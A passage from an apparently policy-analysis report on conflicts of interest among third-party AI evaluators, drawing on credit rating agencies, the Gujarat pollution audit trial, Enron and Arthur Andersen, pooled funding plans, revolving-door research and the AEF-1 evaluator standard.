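Re-checks alone are enough here only because the client is fairly small. If the contract were worth twice as much, the expected loss would be $1.6 million and leniency would be profitable again.

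Assignment by an outside body also has weaknesses when used alone. The developer could still bribe the tester, and without re-checks any bribe above $300,000 would exceed the tester's expected penalty. A tester with a guaranteed fee might also do less work. If a superficial test saved it $400,000 in staff time, it would profit even after subtracting the expected penalty. With re-checks, a bribe or saving would have to exceed $1.2 million to be profitable.

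In this model, changing only who pays has no effect. If a common fund paid the fee but the developer still picked the tester, the tester would be just as likely to lose its next contract after a harsh report. V can also be something other than money, such as the value of an invitation to test the next model, which is what it would be for METR, since METR takes no fees.

### The credit rating agencies before 2008

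Credit rating agencies grade bonds and other debts by how likely investors are to be repaid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate them. A bank that couldn't get AAA, the top grade, from one agency would go to a more compliant one, according to the policy analyst Keller Scholl in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

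A US Senate investigation later obtained the agencies' internal emails. Its chairman said in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) that the three largest agencies had raised their yearly revenue from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex securities. By 2010 the agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA securities that issuers had built from risky subprime mortgages in 2006. An analyst at Standard & Poor's complained that the agency could have released a new rating model months earlier if it hadn't had to massage the numbers "to preserve market share". A Merrill Lynch banker agreed to a Moody's fee on the assumption that the agency would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings", though Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of its fees.

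Levin blamed the faulty ratings on the conflict of interest, but also on a lack of data on new kinds of mortgage, a shortage of staff and a failure to allow for fraud by lenders and borrowers. An agency with no conflict would probably still have got many of these ratings wrong. But a lack of data doesn't explain why Standard & Poor's revamped one of its models in the summer of 2005 and then put it on hold for more than a year. Internal emails show that staff expected the revamped model to force downgrades. AI testers also have very little data on the worst harms they look for, which makes it easy to pass off a lenient judgement as an honest one.

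*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of the conflict. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated companies probably had more business at stake, as the model predicts for a larger V. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them.

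After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered taking the choice of rating agency away from the banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the SEC, the US securities regulator, to study the idea and then set up a system for assigning agencies, as far as it judged necessary. The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), a staff study, compared assignment with two milder reforms. According to the law firm Orrick, the report recommended only a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held one in May 2013. No assignment system followed, and issuers still pay for most ratings.

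### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that a different system can work comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly emissions audit. The factories hired and paid the auditors themselves. The rules limited each audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who cheated, but few people trusted the results. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

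In 2009 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan began a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
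2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in the air, but the re-checks found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the re-checks. Duflo and colleagues concluded that the auditors were making up figures that looked legal without attracting attention.

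Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. So the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors, which is strong evidence that the old system itself had been corrupting the reports.

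The plants also polluted less, with average emissions falling by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants' readings varied). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research centre that worked on the trial, gives the fall as 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so an accurate report carried little risk for the other plants. Honest AI testing would have the same limitation if nobody had to act on the findings.

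The changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had no randomly chosen group without bonuses for comparison. They argued that each part depends on the others, for much the same reasons as in the model. Re-checks are a weak incentive if a lenient auditor still gets more work, and side payments can easily undermine higher pay if nobody re-checks.

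Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The regulator's leaders approved it in 2012, but the required court approval came only in 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which helped to fund the trial. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random and fees have been fixed. As of 2019, though, officials still reviewed the reports themselves and did not send anyone to re-check the readings on site. This combination, which the trial never tested, removes the reward for pleasing the plant but does little to stop an auditor from skimping or taking a bribe. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the Gujarat system but changed nothing.

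It's uncertain how well these results would carry over to AI. Re-checks would suit capability evaluations, because a second tester can run the same hacking tasks on the same version of a model and compare scores, just as a second laboratory can repeat a chimney measurement. They would work much less well for judging whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, because two honest experts might disagree. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms to draw from, while a single AI specialism may have only two or three.

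### Pooled funds and levies

Several researchers want developers to pay into a common fund that chooses the testers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed a voluntary version. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. Each company would then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the entry requirements for assessors, select and pay them, and rotate them after a fixed period.

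Even the top of that range is a quarter of the $200 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend on evaluation. A more serious weakness is that a company unhappy with its assessors could stop paying. It couldn't punish one assessor directly, but the fund's managers would know that harsh findings might drive a contributor away.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would therefore make payment compulsory. Their plan, published in November 2026, works as follows:

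1. A law requires developers to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation their models will need.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. It sits within the body that approves independent verification organisations (IVOs) but has its own governance, in which neither developers nor IVOs take part.
3. Approved IVOs bid for each job by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they will need.
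4. A committee first rejects bids that fall short on skill or security, and only then compares prices. If several IVOs qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
5. The developer may object to the chosen IVO if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it may not pick a replacement.
6. The administrator pays as the IVO reaches agreed stages, whatever it finds. A separate reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original IVO can veto.

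The reserve could serve the same purpose as Gujarat's re-checks if the administrator used it at random as well as after complaints. Bidding matches skills to jobs better than a lottery would, but it gives the committee a lot of discretion. An IVO would have reason to please the committee, which is an improvement only if the committee wants accurate reports. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the bodies their plan needs don't exist yet. Kalkar and Chowdhury also work for Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems, so they too have an interest in how the work is funded.

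The plan's compulsory fee is modeled partly on the levy that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The law requires these companies and securities brokers to pay the levy, and those that don't pay face legal action. The levy is a precedent for making an industry fund its own oversight, but not for assigning testers, because it pays only for the regulator. Companies still choose their auditors and pay them directly.

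US drug regulation is a closer parallel. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and a company that dislikes the agency's standards can't take its application to a different US regulator. By contrast, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Such a gift protects a tester only until the money runs out, and Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta for more.

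### Britain's skilled-person reviews

British financial regulation takes a middle course. If the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is worried about a bank, insurer or other regulated firm, it can order a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA sets the review's scope and the firm pays. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, either the firm proposes an expert and hires them once the FCA approves, or the FCA hires one directly.

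The FCA seldom uses its power to hire the expert itself. *Skilled person reports 2025/26* lists 31 reviews, and the firm under review appointed the expert in 26 of them. In the following quarter the FCA ordered eight more reviews and hired none of the experts. The 19 reviews completed in 2025/26 cost £2.5 million on average.

Before approving an expert, the FCA considers whether they have the right skills, whether they would be judging their own earlier work and whether they are detached enough from the firm. A chapter of its rulebook, *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons*, also lets the FCA give the firm a shortlist. An expert appointed by the FCA sends the report straight to the regulator. If the firm makes the appointment, the report normally goes through the firm, which can comment on it in writing before the FCA receives it.

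In terms of the model, an expert that needs the regulator's approval can lose work by displeasing either the client or the regulator. Eleven expert firms did all 31 reviews, an average of nearly three each, so a firm that covered up problems might please one client but risk losing the regulator's approval for its next job. This works only if the regulator can recognise a weak report, so an AI regulator would need its own technical staff. An approval scheme would still be much easier to set up than a national fund, and it would take control over the scope of the test away from the developer, even if the developer still proposed the tester.

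### Scholl's objection to a market of licensed verifiers

Fathom's plan for IVOs leaves more of the choice to developers. The government would set safety standards in terms of results and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. A developer could choose to have one of these organisations certify it and gain partial protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar market in 2023.

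Scholl objects that developers would choose quick, cheap verifiers that demand only the minimum. He thinks a government licence would not prevent this, because the credit rating agencies had government recognition too. Their penalties came about a decade late and never threatened their survival, whereas strictness would have lost them customers at once. He also notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000.

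Scholl argues that assigning verifiers at random, the obvious remedy, would defeat the purpose of the market. Fathom expects competition to make verifiers develop better ways of measuring safety, but a verifier gains nothing by being better than its rivals if work is assigned at random.

The advocates rely on the licence to keep verifiers honest. Under Fathom's plan, a verifier that fails to achieve the results the government sets can lose its licence, and with it all its clients. In the model, that makes P very large. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, also argues that licensed experts can "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to do with them. Hadfield and Clark's version would also let a private regulator impose penalties on a developer, so dropping the developer as a client, and losing the income, would not be its only sanction.

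This reply works if the government can tell quickly that a verifier has failed. For common harms, such as biased hiring software, it might compare complaints and error rates across verifiers within a year or two. For a rare catastrophe, a careless verifier could go for years without a visible failure, and the chance of exposure would stay low however large the penalty. Governments may also hesitate to close a verifier if only a handful exist, just as they have hesitated to close the largest accounting firms. Scholl's argument is stronger on catastrophic risks unless the plan also includes re-checks.

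His dilemma between competition and random assignment is less severe than it looks, though, because verifiers can be rewarded for better work without the developer deciding who gets the reward. They can compete for a fund administrator's approval, as in Kalkar and colleagues' plan, or for accuracy bonuses, as in Gujarat.

### What assigned testers would cost

Random assignment suited Gujarat because all the auditors held the same certificate and took the same measurements. A lottery among AI testers could assign a specialist in testing for deception to assess a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses. The administrator can avoid this by drawing only from organisations approved for the specific kind of test. If only one organisation is qualified, assigning it still helps because the developer can't replace it with a less qualified one.

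Delay is harder to avoid. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months, or roughly 42 working days. A proper evaluation may need 20 of those days. If bidding, security checks and a possible objection took another 20, the process would fill almost all the time between releases. An administrator should therefore assign testers to a developer in advance, for a year or more, rather than start looking for them when a model is ready.

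Longer assignments would also let testers keep using what they have learned about a system. A tester needs time to learn a developer's tools and internal procedures, and a newcomer may miss what an experienced team would notice. Duflo and colleagues made this point about financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, and suggested assignments of more than one year where there is a lot to learn. The British regulator also treats an expert's knowledge of the firm as an advantage. Long contact can make a tester too friendly with the developer, so assignments need an end date, but that friendliness does much less harm when the developer can't decide whether the tester stays.

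Whoever assigns the testers gains power over them. The Trump administration officials who distrusted testers linked to effective altruism could have shut them out entirely if they had controlled assignments. A future administration might favour testers friendly to industry, or hostile to it. Fixed terms for the committee, published selection rules and written reasons for each choice would make such favouritism easier to spot. A lottery among qualified testers leaves the least room for favouritism, so it is a good option wherever several organisations can do the job equally well.

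## Advisory work, former employees and the small pool of qualified testers

Even if an outside body assigned every tester, it would have to choose among people who have advised developers, have worked for them or might want to work for them. These ties are harder to remove than fees, because the work that creates them often makes people good at testing frontier models.

### Testing one's own advice

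Self-review can leave gaps in a test. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives dangerous instructions when the user writes in a rare language, and suggests a filter that translates each request into English before checking it. If the developer hires the same tester to check the filter, the tester will probably try the attacks they had in mind when they suggested it and may overlook others. Reporting that the filter failed would also mean admitting that their advice was bad.

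A rule can't forbid every suggestion, since reporting a flaw already tells the developer what needs fixing. Financial auditors tell clients about weaknesses in their controls but leave the clients to design the remedy, and the same boundary would work for AI. A tester could describe a failure in enough detail for the developer to reproduce it, but wouldn't write the fix or charge for help with it. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. A tester who has already contributed to a fix should leave the re-test to someone else. Selling products can create the same conflict. Apollo Research, which is building a monitoring tool, would be reviewing its own work if it tested a developer that relied on that tool.

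The boundary between advising and assessing is harder to keep for embedded assessors. Anthropic expects them to observe models during training and to speak directly to its employees. An engineer may ask an assessor about a training plan, and a casual answer can affect the model that the assessor has to judge months later. A written log of such advice would at least show when another assessor should take over.

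### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The best-known failure by a firm that sold both audits and advice is Arthur Andersen's at the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit in the 1990s, so it was checking controls that its own staff had helped to run.

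Some of the other work concerned partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. William Powers, who led an inquiry for Enron's board, reported in February 2002 that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two sets of deals with these partnerships. Andersen then approved the accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years' profits by $586 million.

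In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and they kept it. According to an internal email about the meeting, they thought the fees could reach $100 million a year and decided that the nature of the fees mattered more than their size. Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off the account.

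The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was about 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the partners in charge of the account had far more to lose than the firm as a whole.

It's hard to say how much the consulting work was to blame, since Andersen would have had $25 million a year to lose even without it. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined whether US auditors with large consulting fees were less willing to warn that a struggling client might go out of business, and found no significant link. The paper suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations more than they valued the fees. AI testers have less to fear, because a mistaken pass is less likely to come to light and courts have little experience of such cases. The case for a ban is therefore stronger in AI testing than the accounting evidence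 alone would support.

### The services that auditors may no longer sell

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act names eight kinds of service that an auditor may not sell to a public company it audits, and lets the PCAOB add others. Several have close equivalents in AI testing:

| Service barred by the Act | Nearest equivalent for an AI tester |
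|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Writing the developer's own risk report |
| Designing financial information systems | Building a model's safeguards or monitoring tools |
| Internal audit | Running the developer's in-house safety tests |
| Management functions | Deciding whether a model is ready for release |
| Legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit | Arguing the developer's case to courts or lawmakers |

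The others are valuations, actuarial work, and investment services such as broking. Auditors may still sell some services, including most tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

The entry on internal audit matters for the White House accord because a firm that supplied both a developer's internal control team and its outside auditor would be checking its own staff's work.

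The Act restricts what auditors can sell to the companies they audit, so an accounting firm can still sell consulting to other companies. This approach works less well for AI testing because there are only six major developers. A tester that advised three of them and tested the other three would be judging its own clients' rivals. It could more safely earn extra income by advising hospitals or banks on the AI they use, as long as it doesn't also sell them a developer's model.

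### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Accenture was the consulting half of the Andersen organisation until it broke away in 2000, and it had no part in the Enron audit. It now faces a similar question about its work with Anthropic.

In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its partnership with Accenture would involve more than training staff. The two companies would sell a joint product built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, develop services for banks, hospitals and governments, and invest in a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture. In September 2026 Accenture announced a team that would work alongside Anthropic's staff to evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended.

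US audit rules provide a useful test for a tester's relationship with a developer. The SEC considers whether a relationship gives auditors and their client a shared or conflicting interest, has auditors check their own work, has them act as the client's managers or employees, or makes them advocates for the client.

Accenture clearly has a shared interest with Anthropic, because it earns money when its clients adopt Claude. A report that delayed a model or damaged its reputation could reduce Accenture's sales. Accenture is also close to being an advocate, since the joint business exists partly to persuade large companies to use Claude. Self-review is a smaller problem because it arises only when tests cover software that Accenture designed for its clients. Whether the evaluators will act as employees depends on terms that the companies had not yet settled in September. They would be acting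 as employees if they helped Anthropic's staff choose a replacement for a failed safeguard, but not if they only reported the failure.

The SEC also forbids direct business relationships between auditor and client, apart from ordinary professional services and purchases. Ernst & Young broke this rule in the 1990s by developing and marketing products with PeopleSoft, a software company it audited. In 2004 an SEC judge barred the firm from taking on new public audit clients for six months and ordered it to give up about $1.7 million in fees. The judge didn't need to find any error in PeopleSoft's accounts, because the relationship itself was a violation.

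Under these standards, Accenture could not act as Anthropic's independent auditor. The standards don't bind AI testers, and a developer may hire anyone to look for flaws. But Anthropic presented the partnership as "independent evaluation of frontier AI", and that description is hard to defend while the two companies sell Claude together.

Accenture does offer useful expertise, since Faculty has tested models for leading developers and Accenture knows how large organisations use AI. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* also reports that the deal is non-exclusive, and that Anthropic will use other evaluators and Accenture will evaluate other developers. A lenient report is easier to spot if a second evaluator tests the same things. But Accenture would still want Claude to sell while it evaluated Claude's competitors.

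Accenture could put an internal wall between its evaluators and its sales staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that METR already keeps its embedded team's work hidden from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. Accenture's wall would also have to prevent anyone responsible for Claude sales from influencing an evaluator's pay or promotion. That would be difficult under its present management, because Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, is also Accenture's chief technology officer. Unless Accenture makes that separation, a tester with no Claude business should confirm any Accenture finding on which a release depends.

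### Jobs before and after a test

Employment ties can bias a tester for or against a developer. Someone who has just left a developer may be loyal to old colleagues or hold a grudge, and might have to judge a model they helped to train. Someone who hopes to join a developer has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for moves between developers and auditors in both directions.

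Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting firm may not audit a public company whose chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accountant worked for the firm and took part in that company's audit during the year before the current audit began. This restricts the firm but leaves the person free to take the job. EU law instead restricts the individual, requiring the partner in charge of auditing a listed company, bank or insurer to wait two years before taking a senior management post there.

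Enron also had this tie, as its chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had worked on Enron's audit at Andersen. But he joined Enron in 1991 and rose to that post years later, so the one-year rule would not have stopped Andersen from auditing his accounts. A cooling-off period makes an immediate job offer less tempting, but friendships between former colleagues can last a decade.

Copying the American rule would be dangerous in AI testing. If METR lost the right to test a developer whenever one of its evaluators took a senior job there, the developer could get rid of a strict testing organization by hiring one of its evaluators. METR is also small enough that it could lose a tenth of its staff to five job offers. The restriction should therefore apply to the individual and the developer.

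A private contract may not be enough to enforce a cooling-off period for testers. California, home to several leading developers, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from changing jobs. In 2008 its Supreme Court struck down a clause that barred a former Andersen tax manager from serving his old clients for 18 months. A cooling-off period would need its own legal basis, and California's new law on AI auditors does include employment clauses.

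The SEC bars people who move from a client to its auditor from helping to audit any period in which the client employed them. A similar rule for AI would bar a developer's former employees from testing models developed while they worked there. But developers build new models with the data, code and methods of older ones, so a fixed minimum waiting period is also necessary. One year would cover about six releases at the pace that Kalkar and colleagues describe, which is long enough for much of an employee's inside knowledge to go out of date.

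### Rating analysts who joined companies they had rated

The best evidence on how the hope of a future job affects judgement comes from credit ratings. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Favours were hard to tell from honest upgrades, because a company whose business was improving might both deserve a better rating and hire more people.

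They solved this by comparing the analyst's ratings with another agency's ratings of the same company. Suppose the analyst's agency normally rates a company one notch (one step on the scale) below the other agency. If both agencies raise their ratings by a notch, the company has probably improved. If only the analyst's agency raises its rating, shortly before the company hires the analyst, the extra notch suggests a favour.

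The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they changed jobs. The researchers found no evidence that the same analysts inflated other companies' ratings, so general leniency does not explain the inflation. The inflated ratings also became less informative relative to market measures of the companies' creditworthiness.

The prospect of a job can also encourage good work. In *The Job Rating Game*, Elisabeth Kempf (2020) found that analysts whom investment banks later hired had been more accurate, on average, than their colleagues. A developer's safety team likewise wants people who are good at finding flaws. The two findings are compatible because the prospect of a job may improve an analyst's work in general but distort their judgement of the company they expect to join.

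A narrow rule can deal with that distortion. The international ethics code for accountants requires firms to make audit staff report job negotiations with a client, so that the firm can take them off the audit. AI testers could likewise report job talks with a developer from the first serious conversation, even an informal one. But the rule depends on testers' honesty, and they can hope for a job long before they discuss one.

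Under the Dodd-Frank Act, when an analyst leaves a rating agency for a company they helped to rate in the previous year, the agency must review those ratings and correct any that the conflict affected. This check doesn't rely on anyone's honesty. AI testing organisations could similarly have a new team repeat a departing colleague's most important tests. The results might come too late to delay a release, but repeating the tests would make favours more likely to be exposed, without barring any experts from testing.

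### Why testers and developers know each other

Testing a frontier model requires knowledge that few people can acquire outside the companies. Developers still hold most of the expertise in frontier AI safety, according to a Fortune (2026) commentary. Elizabeth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Miles Brundage spent about six years there before he began working on outside audits. People also move from testing organizations to developers. Tomek Korbak worked for the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni for Apollo Research before they joined OpenAI, which dismissed them both in October.

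Drawing on *Going pro?* by Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and as overlapping heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they contract. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026) found "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and developers' employees, who often share friends, professional networks and "similar schools of thought" about the nature of AI risks. They warned that this could produce an ideological "monoculture" and weaken evaluators' scrutiny of one another's methods and findings.

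A monoculture can leave gaps in testing even when the testers are strict. Two groups that both worry mainly about models escaping human control might test for it very strictly, yet pay little attention to privacy or users' mental health. Conflict-of-interest rules don't help much, because if a tester steps aside over a friendship, the replacement may have gone to the same conferences and formed the same opinions.

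Shared views are not proof of bias, since people who study the same evidence often agree for good reasons. Former employees also include some of the developers' harshest critics, such as Daniel Kokotajlo. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly suggest that evaluators may hold views about AI but must not let those views determine the result in advance. They cite forensic science, where unconscious bias can affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue.

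### Who is left out of 100 specialists

Strict rules would remove a large part of this pool. Take 100 specialists who can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, none of whom now works for a developer. Assume the following:

- 40 hold shares or stock units in at least one developer.
- 30 left a developer within the past two years, and 24 of them are among the 40 shareholders.
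- 20 give a developer paid advice, and 11 of them have one of the other ties as well.
- 20 of the 100 have tested an unreleased frontier model, and 15 of these experienced testers have at least one tie.
- A third of the people with ties have one to the particular developer whose model needs testing.

The table applies the rules one after another. The split among experienced testers in the middle rows is also assumed.

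| Rule | Specialists left | Experienced testers left |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 20 |
| No shares in any developer | 60 | 9 |
| Also no job at any developer in the past two years | 54 | 7 |
| Also no paid advice to any developer | 45 | 5 |
| All three rules, but only for the developer being tested | 82 | 15 |

Of the 45 specialists who pass all three industry-wide rules, only five have tested an unreleased model, too few for each of the six major developers to have its own experienced lead tester. If the rules cover only ties to the developer under test, 15 experienced testers remain.

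If three of the six people whom the employment ban removes left their developers more than a year ago, and none of the three gives paid advice, shortening the ban to one year would raise the number of eligible testers from 45 to 48. The other 24 recent leavers would still be ineligible because of their shares. Under these assumptions, helping people to sell their shares would increase the supply of testers more than shortening the ban would.

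The numbers will differ in real fields, and the result depends most on how many people have more than one tie. If no one had more than one of these ties, the same rules would remove 90 people and leave ten. A registry that recorded ties would let regulators do this calculation with actual figures before choosing a rule.

### Keeping the expertise

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) concludes that because there are few qualified testers, it is particularly important to disclose and manage conflicts proportionately. That is right for weak or distant ties, but disclosure is not enough when testers are judging their own work or negotiating for a job with the developer. They should be recused from testing that developer's systems but can go on testing others.

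Mixed teams can include people with less direct ties to the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations work together when none has all the necessary skills, and Kalkar and colleagues would keep one lead organisation accountable for the result. In a team of six, two former employees of the developer might explain its systems and suggest attacks. The other four would have no ties to the developer. Three of them would run the tests and score the results, and the fourth would lead the team and sign the report.

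The leader's signature gives little assurance if the leader can't tell when a former employee is steering the team away from a problem. An eminent accountant with no knowledge of machine learning would be independent but easy to mislead. The leader needs enough technical skill to reject a colleague's advice, and at least one other member should also be able to challenge it. A former employee of a rival developer could fill that second role well because they have seen how another company handles the same problem. The team would have to disclose that tie, and the leader would have to make the final judgement.

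Charnock and colleagues note that rotating embedded assessors reduces continuity, but replacing one or two members at a time would keep some of the team's knowledge.

Other professions could also supply testers. Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues advise that proper evaluation needs experts in fields from privacy and cybersecurity to mental health and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). They also want auditors to examine the incentives inside AI companies. Many experts in these fields have never worked for a developer and are less likely to share its staff's assumptions. In the same report, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposed that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Reviewers from other disciplines would be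 especially useful because they might question choices that people in AI safety take for granted.

New testers need practice as well as instruction. They can get much of it on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories, with some hidden among routine cases so that the evaluator doesn't know which cases are tests. For AI, an examiner could plant a known weakness in a model and see whether the trainee finds it.

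Training will help only if the trainees remain testers. A programme that produced 20 independent specialists a year would raise the 45 in the example to 85 after two years if everyone stayed, but to only 65 if developers hired half of the trainees. Testing organisations can't match the developers' pay, so whoever funds the training should also fund long-term posts for the people who complete it.

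## Who controls the methods, the findings and their publication

A tester who has no financial ties to a developer and has never worked for one can still lack independence if the developer controls the test or the report, and a check of the tester's finances would not reveal this. Suppose a charity pays a tester to find out whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. Without its safeguards, the model would give useful help in 30 of 100 attempts. The developer could keep the public from learning this by supplying only the version with safeguards, which helps in two of 100 attempts, or by insisting that the report call the help "occasional". It could also use a confidentiality clause to delay the report until the model has been on sale for months.

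According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading developers largely control what testers assess, what the public reads and how people interpret the results. Control over what testers assess is the hardest to notice, because every sentence in the report may be true. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) includes two different jobs for outside testers, confirming a developer's claims and bringing independent methods. A tester who only repeats the developer's hacking tasks can catch a wrong score but will miss any hacking ability those tasks don't measure.

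Kalkar and colleagues want the tester to record a plan before testing starts, and to document and justify any later change. The report would separate planned tests from exploratory ones. If the plan called for a model without safeguards and the developer refused to supply one, readers could see what was missing. The tester could also conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so the developer would gain less by withholding evidence.

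### What evaluation reports used to leave out

Until recently, most evaluation reports contained little to help readers judge who had controlled the test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, of which developers wrote 13 and outside testers (METR, Apollo and the UK's testing institute) wrote seven. Each report scored 0 on a topic if it gave no information, 1 if it gave minimal information and 2 if it gave comprehensive information.

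Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about the testers' access and resources, and only three about how the testers were selected or paid. No report scored a 2 on either topic. The three that mentioned selection or payment were all written by developers, two by Google and one by Cohere. All seven reports by outside testers scored zero on selection and payment, although the topic mattered most in those reports. Twelve reports described the testers' expertise, but only three described their background.

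The sample is small, and the researchers chose it for its focus on frontier systems, so the exact proportions may not hold for the whole field. They scored how much each report disclosed, not how well the testers did their work. As a remedy, they proposed "audit cards", a standard set of facts to publish with each evaluation, including who did it, what access they had, who paid and who reviewed the result.

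### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers much of the same ground but also sets conditions for the test itself. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and version 1 is dated 4 December 2025. Conrad Stosz of Transluce is the lead author, and the co-authors include Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio. The testers therefore wrote their own rules. They know well how developers put pressure on a test, but they also had a reason to avoid rules that would disqualify their colleagues.

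The standard covers five areas:

1. **Access and resources.** The tester needs enough access and time to answer the question. This is the source of the 20-day guideline that the Astra test missed.
2. **Conflicts of interest.** The developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the tester, and the tester must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.
3. **Analytic autonomy.** The tester decides how to test and what the results mean.
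4. **Transparency.** The tester describes the methods and results openly enough for readers to interpret them.
5. **Sensitive information.** The tester protects material that would be dangerous or improper to publish.

AEF-1 includes a checklist that testers can publish alongside a report. In it, they state, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. They must also disclose whether a competitor owns part of the testing organisation. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's public letter of 18 September, lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the early adopters.

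The standard does not bind developers, so a tester who gets too little time can only refuse the work or disclose the shortfall. Disclosure still helps, because readers can compare the time the tester got with the guideline.

### Ties that AEF-1 leaves to the tester's judgement

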